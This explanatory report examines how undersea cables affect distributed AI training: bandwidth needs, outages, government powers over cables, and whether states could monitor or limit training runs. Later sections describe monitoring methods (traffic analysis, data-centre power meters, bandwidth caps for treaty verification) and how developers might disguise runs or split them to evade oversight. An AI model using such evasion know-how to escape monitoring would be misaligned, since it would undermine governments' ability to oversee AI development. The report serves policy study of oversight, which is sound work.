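Many faults leave other cables intact, so the data can take a longer route. A detour of 4,000 km each way adds 40 milliseconds to the round trip, which is 0.4% of a 10-second step. A 20,000 km detour adds 2%. With Streaming DiLoCo, the chips would not have to wait for the data.

Finding room on the other cables can be harder. Suppose a route has ten equal cables, each half full. If one fails, the other nine can take over its traffic and run at 56% of capacity. If five fail, the remaining five are full. If six fail, the traffic is 125% of the remaining capacity, and some customers have to send less or wait.

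Real cables fill up sooner than this because not all of their spare capacity is lit or for sale. A developer that leased fibre only on the broken cable has no right to use the others, so it may have to switch to low-communication training and look for 4 Gbps of capacity instead of 16 Tbps.

### Leased lines, satellites and aircraft

The table compares possible replacements for the broken link. It assumes that each exchange of the trillion-parameter model uses 4-bit updates, or 4 terabits in each direction. The satellite speed and delivery time are also assumptions, since both vary by place and provider.

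| Replacement | Time for one exchange | Training steps in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps wavelength on another cable | 40 s | 4 |
| 10 Gbps line on another cable | 400 s | 40 |
| Satellite link of 1 Gbps | 67 minutes | 400 |
| Drives sent by air, 24 hours door to door | 24 hours | 8,640 |

A leased wavelength is the best of these options, and it costs much less than leaving chips idle. In Epoch AI's design, a rack of 72 chips costs $3 million, so a site with 10,000 chips would cost about $420 million. If the chips last four years, each idle day wastes about $285,000. That would pay for a 100 Gbps wavelength between London and New York for more than four years, at about $5,500 a month. The developer should sign the lease before a fault, while capacity is still easy to get.

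A 1 Gbps satellite link could keep the trillion-parameter run going if the sites exchanged updates every 400 steps, an interval that researchers have tried only on small models. The link would be too slow for Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, because each 4-bit update would take more than three days to send.

Aircraft can carry almost any amount of data, but slowly. The trillion-parameter model's full 16-bit update is 2 terabytes and fits on a single drive. The larger model's update is 144 terabytes and could fit in a case of drives. Delivering it in 24 hours is equivalent to using a 13 Gbps link, but the sites would train for at least 8,640 steps between exchanges, over four times the longest interval in the DiLoCo tests. Reinforcement learning would also suffer, because with five-minute steps, attempts that arrive a day later come from weights 288 steps old, compared with the usual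 two to five. Air freight is more useful for bringing home finished weights from a rented site, or for giving a stranded site a model to run for local users.

### Serving users over the same link

Serving users across an ocean has almost the opposite weaknesses from training. It needs very little bandwidth if the answers are text, though images and video need far more. A token is about four characters, or 32 bits, so a data centre that sends a million tokens per second to users abroad needs about 32 Mbps, plus some overhead. Even the satellite link could carry that. Users wouldn't notice an extra 40 milliseconds in an answer that takes several seconds. Losing 99% of the bandwidth would cripple data parallelism but might make no difference to users reading text.

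A complete cut is worse for users than for a training run, because users need answers immediately. The developer can make up lost training by running longer, though this delays the release. If a customer-service system gets no answers for an hour, receiving them the next day doesn't help, and its owner may move to a competitor.

Companies usually protect their service to users by keeping a copy of the model on each continent, so that requests don't have to cross the ocean. A site cut off from a training run can serve nearby users until the cable is repaired, if it has the weights of a finished model. This earns money and avoids the uncertainty of training separately. If user requests and training updates have to share one surviving cable, a company would probably give users priority and exchange the updates at night, when users need less of the link.

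## What powers do governments have over undersea cables?

Most cable outages are accidents, but governments can also cause outages deliberately, prolong accidental ones, or stop a company from building a cable. Different states hold these powers, which take effect at very different speeds.

| Power | Who has it | How long it takes | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a new cable | A state where the cable would land, or one with leverage over its builders | Years | Cables from California to Hong Kong |
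| Delay a repair | Whoever controls the waters around the break | Weeks to months | Red Sea, 2024 |
| Interrupt a working cable | A state with a landing station, or anyone with a suitable ship | Minutes to hours | Germany's cables, 1914 |

### What the law of the sea allows

The main treaty is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It has 171 parties, according to Murphy (2025), in *Redundancy, Resiliency, Repair*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. The United States never joined, but it treats most of the rules as binding custom. A government's rights over a cable depend on how far the cable is from its coast:

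- Up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) out is the territorial sea, where the coastal state has sovereignty over the water and the seabed. It can refuse a cable, dictate the route or charge for a permit.
- From there to 200 nautical miles (370 km), and further where the continental shelf extends, the coastal state has rights to natural resources such as fish and oil. Other states may still lay and maintain cables. The coastal state can take reasonable measures to protect its use of those resources, but it can't demand a say over a cable's route, as it can for a pipeline.
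- On the high seas, any state may lay cables.

If the MAREA cable between the United States and Spain ran straight out from both coasts, only 44 of its 6,600 km (0.7%) would lie in territorial waters. Those 44 km give both countries control over the cable, because it cannot carry data without its two ends.

Narrow straits are an exception to this pattern. The Strait of Hormuz is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest point, so the territorial seas of Iran and Oman cover it completely, and a new cable needs permission from one of them. Foreign ships have a right to sail through such a strait, but not to lay cables in it. Archipelago states such as Indonesia must let foreign owners maintain existing cables that cross their waters without landing, but they can refuse new ones.

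### Landing licences in the United States

In 1920 the US Navy stopped a ship from landing a Western Union cable at Miami because the cable would have connected to a British company's line to Brazil. The president's authority to do this was doubtful, so Congress settled the question with the Cable Landing License Act of 1921, which requires a licence to land or operate a cable between the United States and a foreign country.

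The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, has exercised the president's power to license undersea cables since 1954. The act cited in the FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026) lets it withhold or revoke a licence when doing so "will promote the security of the United States".

Revoking a licence is a slow way to stop traffic, because the holder is entitled to notice and a chance to be heard. For comparison, security agencies recommended in April 2020 that the FCC revoke China Telecom's right to offer telecom services in the United States, which is separate from a cable licence. The FCC agreed 18 months later, and the company then had 60 days to stop.

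Security agencies advise the FCC through a committee known as Team Telecom. The attorney general chairs it, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security are members. It has 120 days for a first review, starting only once the applicant has answered its questions, and can take another 90. The committee can recommend approval, refusal, or approval with a mitigation agreement, in which the owner accepts security conditions.

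### Cables that never reached Hong Kong

Google, Facebook and a Chinese-owned partner applied in 2017 to operate the Pacific Light Cable Network, a cable of about 12,800 km between Los Angeles and Hong Kong. In June 2020, when most of the cable was already on the seabed, the committee known as Team Telecom recommended that the FCC refuse the Hong Kong connection. It argued that a landing in Hong Kong would give the Chinese government a way to collect Americans' data.

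Google and Facebook reapplied for a licence covering only the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines, and Team Telecom supported this in December 2021. The licence took over four years to negotiate. Its conditions included yearly assessments of the risk to sensitive data, and the companies had to be able to restrict or stop traffic on the cable within 24 hours.

Facebook and its partners withdrew applications for two more Hong Kong cables, Bay to Bay Express and Hong Kong–Americas. In all three cases, the committee's opposition was enough without a formal refusal from the FCC. Older cables between the United States and China stayed in service.

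### The US rules of 2025 and 2026

The FCC has since turned much of this case-by-case practice into general rules. The rules it adopted in August 2025 were its first comprehensive update in 25 years (Federal Register, 2025). The FCC now presumes it should refuse applications from any company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Mondaq's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment On Additional Measures* lists the adversaries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime of Venezuela. Owners of existing cables that land in one of these countries must file a report every year.

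On 25 June 2026 the FCC (2026) extended licensing to the owners and operators of the terminal equipment on shore. On many modern cables, a company that buys a fibre pair can attach its own terminal equipment, sometimes in a data centre well inland. Such a company could previously run part of a cable without a licence. It now receives a blanket licence automatically, unless a foreign adversary controls it or it has a record of serious violations.

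The exclusion applies only to new terminal equipment. Chinese companies that already run such equipment on a US cable don't have to remove it, but they must file a yearly report. The FCC doesn't know how many of these companies there are. In 2025 it decided to require a one-time report from cable licence holders on who owns and operates the terminal equipment on their cables, but in its June 2026 draft it still expected to collect this information "in the near future".

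Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026) describes several other parts of the decision:

- Licensees may not add important electronic equipment from producers under a foreign adversary's control. This rules out HMN Tech, the Chinese cable builder.
- They may not use service companies under such control, or any that can access the cable from an adversary country. Urgent repairs at sea are exempt, because the security risk is lower there and specialised ships are scarce. The owner only has to disclose each use of the exemption within 30 days.
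- Applicants who meet ten security standards normally skip Team Telecom's review, though the committee has 30 days to object. One standard is that the cable must not connect, even through a branching unit, to a cable that lands in an adversary country.

The fast track gives companies a reason to keep new cables away from China even where no rule forbids a connection. A developer that wants a cable between two allied countries may get its licence months sooner.

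US agencies disagreed about the terminal licences. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA not Sold on New Licensing for Subsea Cable Terminals* (2026) reports that the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecom agency, worried about the effect on the market and suggested that a simple notification might be enough. The Department of Homeland Security saw no significant extra burden for large operators. The FCC counted Microsoft as an opponent and Anthropic, the AI developer, as a supporter.

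The rules are only partly in force. The FCC (2026) set 25 September 2026 as the effective date of the final rule but delayed many provisions indefinitely. Akin explains that most of the delayed provisions first need approval from the White House budget office because they require companies to file information.

### China's response

China's foreign ministry objected in July 2026 that "politicizing and over-securitizing" cables would threaten global connectivity, according to Global Times' *Politicizing submarine cable issues threatens global connectivity*. On 5 August, the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, announced countermeasures against the FCC and the Department of Homeland Security. Its grievances included submarine cables, drones, routers, testing laboratories and the addition of more than 40 Chinese entities to a US forced-labour list.

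None of the countermeasures concerned cables. China tightened export controls on drones and their parts, suspended some factory inspections by US certification bodies and opened an investigation into imported office equipment. It also put Compliance Testing LLC and six other US entities on a list of targets. China's commerce ministry called this response restrained and threatened further measures if the US imposed new restrictions. China could have retaliated by delaying cable permits in the South China Sea, but that would also have hurt its own telecom companies and its neighbours.

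### Pressure on suppliers abroad

The US government can't use licensing to control cables that never touch the United States, so it has used other means to influence them. Reuters reported in 2023 on the contest to build SeaMeWe-6, which runs about 19,200 km from Singapore to France. HMN Tech offered to build it for about $500 million, well below the first bid from its American rival, SubCom.

US officials then lobbied the consortium paying for the cable. The US government offered $3.8 million in training grants to telecom companies along the route if they chose SubCom, and diplomats warned that sanctions against HMN Tech could put the investment at risk. In December 2021 the Commerce Department added HMN Tech to its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies. Two months later the consortium chose SubCom, which had cut its price to about $600 million. China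 Telecom and China Mobile left the project.

US export-control law provided the legal basis for the listing, but the lobbying needed no legal basis. Both worked because the cable's owners had to consider whether they could get spare parts for 25 years, and whether American customers might refuse to use a Chinese-built system. The pressure changed who built SeaMeWe-6 but didn't stop the project. Chinese state companies later planned a rival cable between Asia and Europe, with HMN Tech as the builder, so the region may end up with more capacity.

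China could apply similar pressure through ships. Murphy notes that NEC, the Japanese cable builder, owns no cable ships and must charter them, potentially from China. China is also the world's largest shipbuilder.

### Permits in the South China Sea

Before laying a cable, a company surveys the route and asks each coastal state for permits. CSIS's *Risk Beneath the Waves* notes that approvals can take several years and that standards sometimes change during the process. According to Murphy, China has delayed or denied approval for cables that cross its territorial waters. The best-documented case is SJC-2, an Asian cable that opened four and a half years late.

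China clearly has the right to decide on cables within 12 nautical miles of its coast, but it also demands a say over cables farther out. Chinese regulations from 1989 require official consent to a cable's route on the continental shelf, although the law of the sea gives coastal states that right only for pipelines. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Beijing also wanted permits for work outside its internationally recognised waters. In 2016, an arbitration tribunal had already rejected China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea.

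Companies often comply anyway. A cable ship works slowly along a fixed line and can't avoid a coast guard vessel. Many cables in this sea also have Chinese co-owners or landings. A legal challenge would take years, and every month of delay costs money. Foreign Affairs' *The New Arteries of Power* argues that such pressure on surveys, installation and repairs has helped China expand its practical control over the seabed. Some companies choose longer routes instead, which cost more but permanently remove China's leverage over that cable.

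Repair permits give a state leverage over existing cables. A company can route a new cable around difficult waters, but it has to repair a broken one where it lies. Beyond 12 nautical miles, coastal states may not legally impede maintenance, but in practice no court could rule before the repair became urgent. Even a dispute over who may grant the permits can delay a repair, as it did in Yemen in 2024.

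A government can delay a repair only after something else has broken the cable, and the effect depends on how much spare capacity the owner has elsewhere. Delaying one repair may achieve nothing if the traffic has already moved to another cable. A delay does more damage when several breaks happen at once.

### Egypt's land crossing

Egypt's power comes from its territory. Cables between Asia and the Mediterranean cross the country on land, where the law of the sea gives their owners no rights. The owners must pay for the cooperation of Telecom Egypt, the mostly state-owned company that runs the crossings and landing stations. Contract prices seldom become public, so it is hard to say how far they exceed the cost of the service.

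Competition limits what Egypt can charge. Google's Blue-Raman project goes through Israel instead, and high prices in Egypt make such detours more attractive. CSIS's *The Strategic Future of Subsea Cables* says the cables also benefit Egypt by supporting growth in IT services and digital start-ups.

Iran's plan to charge fees for cables in the Strait of Hormuz has a much weaker basis than Egypt's charges. Egypt sells a route across its own land, while the cables in the strait lie in Omani waters, where Iran has no right to charge anyone. Iran's demand relies on its ability to endanger repair ships.

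A government can shut down domestic internet access while letting international traffic through, as Egypt did in 2011. On the night of 27 January, during mass protests, it ordered internet providers to disconnect their customers. A 2003 telecom law allowed the authorities to take control of networks for national security. Most Egyptian networks went offline within about half an hour and stayed offline for five days. The monitoring company Renesys found that traffic passing through Egypt between Europe and Asia continued normally. Cutting that traffic would have angered dozens of countries and done nothing to stop the protests.

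### Switching off or cutting a working cable

A government with a landing station on its territory can order the operator to switch off the terminal equipment. Switching it off takes minutes and leaves the cable undamaged, so service can resume just as quickly. On a cable with several branches, the other countries can usually still reach each other. US law allows the president to close communications facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war, without the hearing that a licence holder would get in peacetime.

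Access through software could have the same effect. CSIS's *Safeguarding Subsea Cables* describes US officials' fears that Chinese companies' involvement in cable projects could let China disconnect whole countries, either remotely or at landing stations. These fears are not reports that China has done so, but they explain why the FCC's new rules focus on terminal equipment and who can access it.

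A government without a landing station has to reach the cable at sea. In shallow water, any ship with an anchor can reach it. In deeper water, an attacker needs special equipment, such as the cutter that China unveiled in 2025. *The New Arteries of Power* puts the cutter's reach at more than 13,000 feet (about 4,000 metres), which would cover large parts of many routes. But parts of Meta's Project Waterworth will lie up to 7,000 metres deep, so the paper is wrong to call the cutter's reach twice the operating depth of undersea cables.

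### Weak protection in peacetime

States that have joined the law of the sea convention must make it a crime for their own ships and people to break a cable deliberately or through serious carelessness. Outside territorial waters, enforcement is mostly up to the ship's flag state, which may do nothing if it has little interest in the case.

Two recent prosecutions show that a government's power to punish cable damage can depend on where the damage occurs. Taiwan could jail the captain of the Togo-flagged ship in 2025 because he had cut the cable inside Taiwan's territorial waters. Finland boarded the tanker Eagle S in December 2024 after the ship's anchor had damaged a power cable and four data cables in the Gulf of Finland. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the charges because the damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial sea. The court ruled that jurisdiction belonged to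 the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, or to the crew's home countries.

An older treaty, the 1884 Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables, lets warships stop a vessel they suspect of damaging a cable and check its papers. The US Navy used this right in 1959, when it boarded the Soviet trawler Novorossiysk off Newfoundland after breaks in several transatlantic cables. But only a few dozen states ever joined the treaty, and the right to check papers does not include a right to arrest the crew.

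### Almost no protection in war

The 1884 treaty exempts countries at war. Britain began cutting Germany's undersea cables within hours of declaring war in August 1914, which forced Germany to send messages by radio or over lines that its enemies could tap.

Neutral owners have had little protection either. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut a British company's cable between Manila and Hong Kong. Arbitrators rejected the company's claim for compensation in 1923. The Hague Regulations of 1907 protect cables between occupied and neutral territory, except in cases of absolute necessity, but they don't cover the open sea.

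Modern law also forbids attacks on purely civilian objects, but a cable that carries both military and civilian traffic may count as a military target. The owner of a large commercial cable can rarely show that no army uses it. An attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage. This rule may restrain a government that cares about its legal position, but it doesn't physically protect a cable, which can fail within minutes of an attack.

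### Patrols, burial and faster permits

Governments have put more effort into protecting cables since 2025, mainly against sabotage that looks like an accident. In January 2025 NATO launched Baltic Sentry, which uses frigates, patrol aircraft and naval drones to watch over cables and pipelines in the Baltic Sea. The European Union followed in February with an action plan to prevent, detect, repair and deter damage. *Beyond the Action Plan* (Folkman, Chihaia and Hernandez, 2025) calls for a broader strategy that also makes Europe's cable industry more competitive.

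Patrols help most where ships are easy to watch and the water is shallow, as in the Baltic, which averages about 55 metres deep and has NATO members on most of its coast. No navy could guard a whole ocean crossing in the same way. Owners can also bury cables more deeply near the shore, but this is expensive. TeleGeography puts burial at 60% of installation costs, although only 12% of the world's network is buried.

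Australia and New Zealand have created zones where they ban fishing and other activities that could damage cables, according to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *International Law and Critical Infrastructure*. Murphy recommends that allied navies escort repair ships in dangerous waters and that the United States put one agency in charge of its cable policy, which is split among several.

Suspected sabotage near Taiwan has made cables a concern for defence ministers in Asia, but the region's most practical agreement is civilian. In 2019, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted guidelines to simplify repair permits. The guidelines are voluntary, so member states can keep their slow permit processes or their rules on local ships and crews. The New York Principles on cable security, which came out of a US-hosted meeting of more than 30 nations in 2024, are also voluntary.

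## Could governments use cables to slow, steer or monitor AI training?

Governments have refused to approve cables, delayed repairs and cut lines in wartime over espionage, territory and military communications, but none of those actions targeted an AI training run. To slow a run, a government would need to control a link that the developer can't easily do without, and even then it might have a simpler way to get the same result.

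### Networks as a source of power

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how commercial networks become tools of coercion. Companies build networks for efficiency, and these tend to grow hubs because newcomers prefer to connect where many others already are. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice by its result, a bargaining advantage an actor gains from its position in a network.

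Their clearest example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012 the European Union, under US pressure, barred SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on a sanctions list. Those banks lost access to the international payment system, and Iran later made lifting the ban a priority in nuclear negotiations.

To monitor other countries through a network or shut them out of it, a state must control a hub and have domestic laws that let it use that control. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could monitor internet traffic this way but lacked the legal tools to exclude other countries. Several administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests. Newer FCC rules have since given the US more power to exclude companies, though mainly from new cables.

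Cables are a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT because there are about 600 cable systems with many different owners. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that roughly 70% of global data flows cross at least one cable that is fully or partly American-owned, up from less than 20% in the early 1990s. The share for Chinese owners is 20 to 30%. These shares indicate how much traffic the US and China could monitor. The researchers also simulated an American embargo to estimate the power to exclude, barring one country at a time from every cable with an American owner. The losses were largest in Central and South America, where countries have the fewest alternatives. A simulated Chinese embargo did less damage, mostly to Asian neighbours and some African countries.

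Those losses are a poor guide to the effect on training. In the model, they come from delay, as workers wait for websites and calls. A training run tolerates delay well but slows down when bandwidth runs out. An embargo that disrupted work in every office in a country might therefore barely affect a training run that needs little communication.

States that use such leverage also encourage others to escape it. Britain restricted access to its cables during the Boer War in 1899, and Germany and France responded by subsidising their own networks. Germany had a direct line to New York by 1900. Across the main cable-owning powers since 1850, Porcellacchia and colleagues find that a one-standard-deviation rise in military threats worldwide goes with 47% more cable building by countries on good terms with the dominant power, and 122% more by countries on bad terms with it. This is a correlation,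 but German and French documents from the time support the explanation that countries built cables to escape this leverage.

### Five possible uses

| Use | Who could do it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new links or attach conditions | States where a cable would land | Adopted for security reasons; only conceivable as a limit on training |
| Interrupt a link in a dispute | States at either end or along the route, or anyone with a suitable ship | Done in wars; only conceivable against a training run |
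| Limit links between sites through chip exports or permits | States that control chip exports, host states | The US counts linked sites together; researchers have discussed limits on networking |
| Read traffic as evidence of joint training | States with landing stations, cloud companies | Governments tap cables for intelligence; researchers propose monitoring traffic for signs of training |
| Agree on bandwidth limits to verify a slowdown | States with large numbers of AI chips | Proposed by researchers |

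### Refusing new links

A government that wanted to keep training runs from spanning an ocean could refuse landing licences for new cables between AI campuses. The developer would lose only future capacity, because existing cables would stay in service. A single existing cable could carry the traffic for any version of the trillion-parameter run in the earlier examples.

A refusal could do more harm to a developer with bigger plans. The 72-trillion-parameter model needs at least 240 Tbps between two sites that synchronise at every step, and the owners of existing Atlantic cables would be unlikely to sell that much to one customer. Without a new cable, the developer could either risk using low-communication training on a far larger model than anyone has tried it on, or put all its sites in one country, if it could get enough power there.

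Blocking a cable like Candle to stop a training run would disproportionately harm other users. The cable carries 570 Tbps, more than 140,000 times the 4 Gbps that low-communication training of the trillion-parameter model requires, so nearly all the lost capacity would be other users'. The developer could still lease a line on another cable.

Refusing a cable can also leave a small country badly connected unless somebody pays for an alternative. Porcellacchia and colleagues describe two such cases in the Pacific. Australia paid for the Coral Sea Cable, which serves Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands, in place of a system that China's Huawei Marine had a contract to build. In 2021 a World Bank tender for the East Micronesia Cable collapsed over US security objections when HMN Tech could have won it. The United States, Japan and Australia then agreed to finance the cable.

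Attaching conditions to a cable licence is less disruptive than refusing it. The owners of the Pacific Light cable must already be able to stop traffic within 24 hours. A government could also require owners to report when a fibre pair connects two sites in the same training run. This requirement is hypothetical for now, but it would place almost no burden on other users. It would work best for a hyperscaler that moves terabits per second over its own fibre, because the company would know what the fibre was used for.

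### Interrupting a link in a dispute

A government could order an operator to switch off a developer's fibre pair, or an enemy could cut the cable. If the developer has a full copy of the model at home, the delay is at most the length of the outage multiplied by the share of the chips that are abroad. A state that hosts a tenth of the chips would have to block the link for at least ten days to delay the model by one day, and a state that hosts half would have to block it for at least two days.

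The developer could also reconnect at a lower bandwidth. Low-communication training fits into ordinary leased capacity, so switching off one fibre pair might only force the developer to change its training method. To stop the exchange reliably, the government would have to close all the country's international connections or stop the campus itself from sending data.

A host government that wanted to stop a joint training run would have good reason to disconnect the data centre rather than the cable. If it can give orders to a landing station, it can normally give orders to a data centre too, and disconnecting the data centre doesn't affect the banks and hospitals that use the same cable. The developer's home government can also order the company to stop. Control over the cable therefore adds most for a state that has authority over neither site, such as a country along the route or an enemy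 with ships.

A state that disrupts cable traffic can rarely single out one customer. If Egypt closed its land crossing to disrupt a training run between Abu Dhabi and Virginia, it would also cut off much of the traffic between Europe and Asia and lose income from the cable owners. An attack at sea is just as indiscriminate. Porcellacchia and colleagues simulated the loss of all of Taiwan's international cables and found severe economic damage to the island, even if satellites carried 1% of its former traffic. Losing those cables would also stop any training run between Taiwan and another country, but the delay to one company's model would be a minor part of the harm.

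The threat of an interruption might still influence a developer. A company choosing between two host countries could prefer the one with more independent routes, or put fewer chips in the one it trusts less. This kind of leverage works before the developer builds the campus, and a host country loses investment if companies believe its government might use it.

### Conditions on chip exports and data-centre permits

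Limiting the connection to a particular data centre would be more precise than any action against a cable. The host country could write the limit into a building permit, and the United States could write it into export licences for advanced chips and refuse further chips to a site that broke it.

Under the US rule of November 2026, regulators count linked data centres together, so links between sites already matter legally. Counting sites together does not cap the bandwidth between them.

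Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on the networking equipment inside a server and the speed of a chip's memory. Those controls would make each machine less useful for training, wherever it was located, but would not restrict the link between continents.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI through its hardware, cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that the value of limits on networking is "increasingly questionable", because developers can now distribute large-scale training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips.

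The usefulness of a cap depends on how low it is. The table uses the earlier examples for a trillion-parameter model.

| What the site does | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|
| Serves a million text tokens per second | 0.03 Gbps |
| Sends back attempts for reinforcement learning | 0.64 Gbps |
| Exchanges 4-bit updates every 100 steps | 4 Gbps |
| Receives new weights every ten minutes | 27 Gbps |
| Exchanges gradients at every step | At least 1,600 Gbps |

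A cap of 100 Gbps would rule out ordinary data parallelism but allow everything else in the table. A cap of 1 Gbps would also rule out the low-communication run in this example, while leaving plenty of room for text. But sending the site one new copy of the model would take almost four and a half hours, and the cap would interfere with video, backups and most business use of a cloud data centre. A 1 Gbps cap is therefore plausible only for a campus that does little except answer text requests.

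The cap would affect the developer and the data centre's other customers, but not other users of the cable. The developer could still use the chips for inference or for a separate training run within the site, so the cap would steer how it used the site without reducing its computing capacity. A government that objected to the training itself would need a different rule.

### Reading traffic as evidence

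Synchronising at every step produces traffic that is easy to notice. In the trillion-parameter example, each site sends the other 16 terabits every 10 seconds for weeks. Encryption hides what the data contain, but someone measuring the line can still see how much crosses it, when and in which direction. Heavy traffic at regular intervals, in equal amounts both ways, would be good grounds for asking the sites' operators what they were doing. It wouldn't prove they were training a model, since companies also copy databases between data centres.

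States with landing stations could take such measurements. Farrell and Newman describe how the United States collected data at landing stations and, without Google's knowledge, tapped the traffic the company used to reconcile data in different countries. Like the traffic that synchronises a model, it ran between one company's data centres, though it served a different purpose. Cutting some links can also make the others easier to watch. After Britain cut Germany's cables in the First World War, it intercepted the Zimmermann Telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance, on a route it could read.

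Cloud companies often know more than anyone could learn from a landing station, because they know which customer is using which chips. Kryś and colleagues think data volumes and internet addresses could help detect a training run that a developer has split among several providers. They expect this to be difficult unless the providers share information, and they think developers could probably disguise the patterns.

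Low-communication training makes evidence from a cable much weaker. At 4 Gbps, each site sends about 43 terabytes a day. That is 0.004% of the traffic on a half-full cable with MAREA's capacity, and it could easily be mistaken for routine copying. The same exchange is easier to notice at the data centre's own connection, where an inspector examines only one site's traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that parties to a treaty could later check it against what the operator had declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers taps closer to the chips, which would record random samples of the data going in and out. Taps farther from the chips reveal less about what the chips are doing, but encryption between chips could make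 even nearby taps hard to use.

A power meter may provide better evidence of training than a network connection. Chips in a synchronous run compute and exchange data in a repeating cycle, which makes the site's electricity use rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a method that detects this pattern even when the operator claims to be doing only inference. The strongest attempt at concealment escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and needed 93% more computing to reach the same loss. Low-communication training between sites probably wouldn't prevent detection, because the chips within each site still synchronise at every step. The meter would show that a site was training but not which other sites were taking part.

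The result is more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought measurements such as power use would be unreliable against a government determined to cheat, although access to the operator's code could help. The newer work tested specific kinds of concealment, so a government with more resources might still find a more effective one.

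Monitoring doesn't slow a run, but it can expose a developer's commercial secrets. Monitoring at a landing station also affects the privacy of everyone else using the cable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists threats to privacy and leaks of sensitive business information among the risks of governing AI through computing, and recommends methods that reveal as little as possible. A monitoring device at the data centre fits that advice better than a cable tap, because the cable also carries other people's traffic.

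### Bandwidth limits in an international agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop training runs above a certain size but to keep serving users. Each would want to check that the other's data centres were only doing inference. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips in a data centre into groups called pods, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. These slow connections could carry text, but sending gradients over them would take far too long.

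One example uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 Nvidia H100 chips. With ordinary data parallelism, each pod has to send and receive about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. That is about 1.5 million times the bandwidth needed to carry text for inference, which is only about 85 kilobytes per second even on generous assumptions.

Even low-communication training needs far more bandwidth than text does. Scher and Thiergart assume that newer methods could cut the data in each exchange by a factor of 100 and make exchanges 100 times less frequent. A pod would then need 13.1 megabytes per second for training, about 150 times as much as for text. They suggest a cap of 125 kilobytes per second (1 Mbps), which would slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold.

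Pipeline parallelism would also be too slow. With one pod for each stage and a model designed to send little between stages, the cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the data a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250, but Meta's actual training run processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

A permanent cap would make the pods useless, because loading the model would take about 75 days. The operator would occasionally need a faster connection, for example once every 48 hours. Scher and Thiergart rate the scheme as highly feasible within two years. It would need inspectors, security cameras and slower network equipment, but the inspectors wouldn't have to see the operator's code.

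They also point out several weaknesses. Images and video could exceed the cap, so sites that handle them would need extra oversight. Better training methods could force governments to lower the cap. The scheme would also be less effective if most of a training run's computing went into generating text for the model to learn from, because that is inference, which the cap is designed to allow.

The same kind of cap would fail on an undersea cable. If two campuses had 100,000 chips each, the text traffic for each campus would be about 530 Mbps on Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, because it grows with the number of chips. If the training steps stayed the same length, the two campuses would still exchange only one compressed update at a time, which takes about 105 Mbps (13.1 megabytes per second). A cap high enough for the text would therefore also let the training through. The limit has to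 apply to small groups of chips, so inspectors need access to the buildings.

This way of limiting training does the least harm to other users of the cable, because it doesn't interfere with the cable. It is also the most politically demanding, because both governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres, and each would have to believe that the other had declared all of its own.

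### Can governments still find the sites?

In interviews with Transformer, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that distributed training would not hide frontier developers. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, even by combining several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already collect data on customers' chip and network use. Connecting many smaller sites would also require large fibre projects that are easy to notice.

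The argument about fibre is strongest for ordinary synchronisation. A company that needs terabits per second across an ocean has to build a cable, buy fibre pairs or lease hundreds of wavelengths, and the sellers and licensing authorities will know, but a run that needs only a few gigabits per second leaves no comparable trace. Heim and Pilz's points about money and chips still hold, because the lower-bandwidth run needs at least as much computing. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could reduce the need for both large sites and large fibre projects.

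Kryś and colleagues are more worried. They describe four risks from training across several sites:

- **Compute structuring:** a developer divides a run among several providers so that no provider sees enough computing to trigger oversight.
- **Proliferation:** more groups can pool their chips to train or improve capable models.
- **Loss of detectability:** authorities can no longer rely on finding one very large data centre.
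- **Loss of shutdownability:** a government may find nobody it can order to stop a run.

The last risk mainly concerns decentralised projects, since a company has managers who can receive an order. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no project was yet fully decentralised, though some aimed to be. They also see benefits in such projects, including less concentrated power and the use of private data that never leave their owners' machines.

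Control over undersea cables does little about any of the four risks, because a volunteer network can run over ordinary internet connections and a company can divide a training run among sites in one country. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends countering hidden distributed training with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for a cluster's memory and computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) predicts that as the facilities that matter become smaller, governments will still be able to supervise the ones they know about, but finding hidden ones will become intractable.

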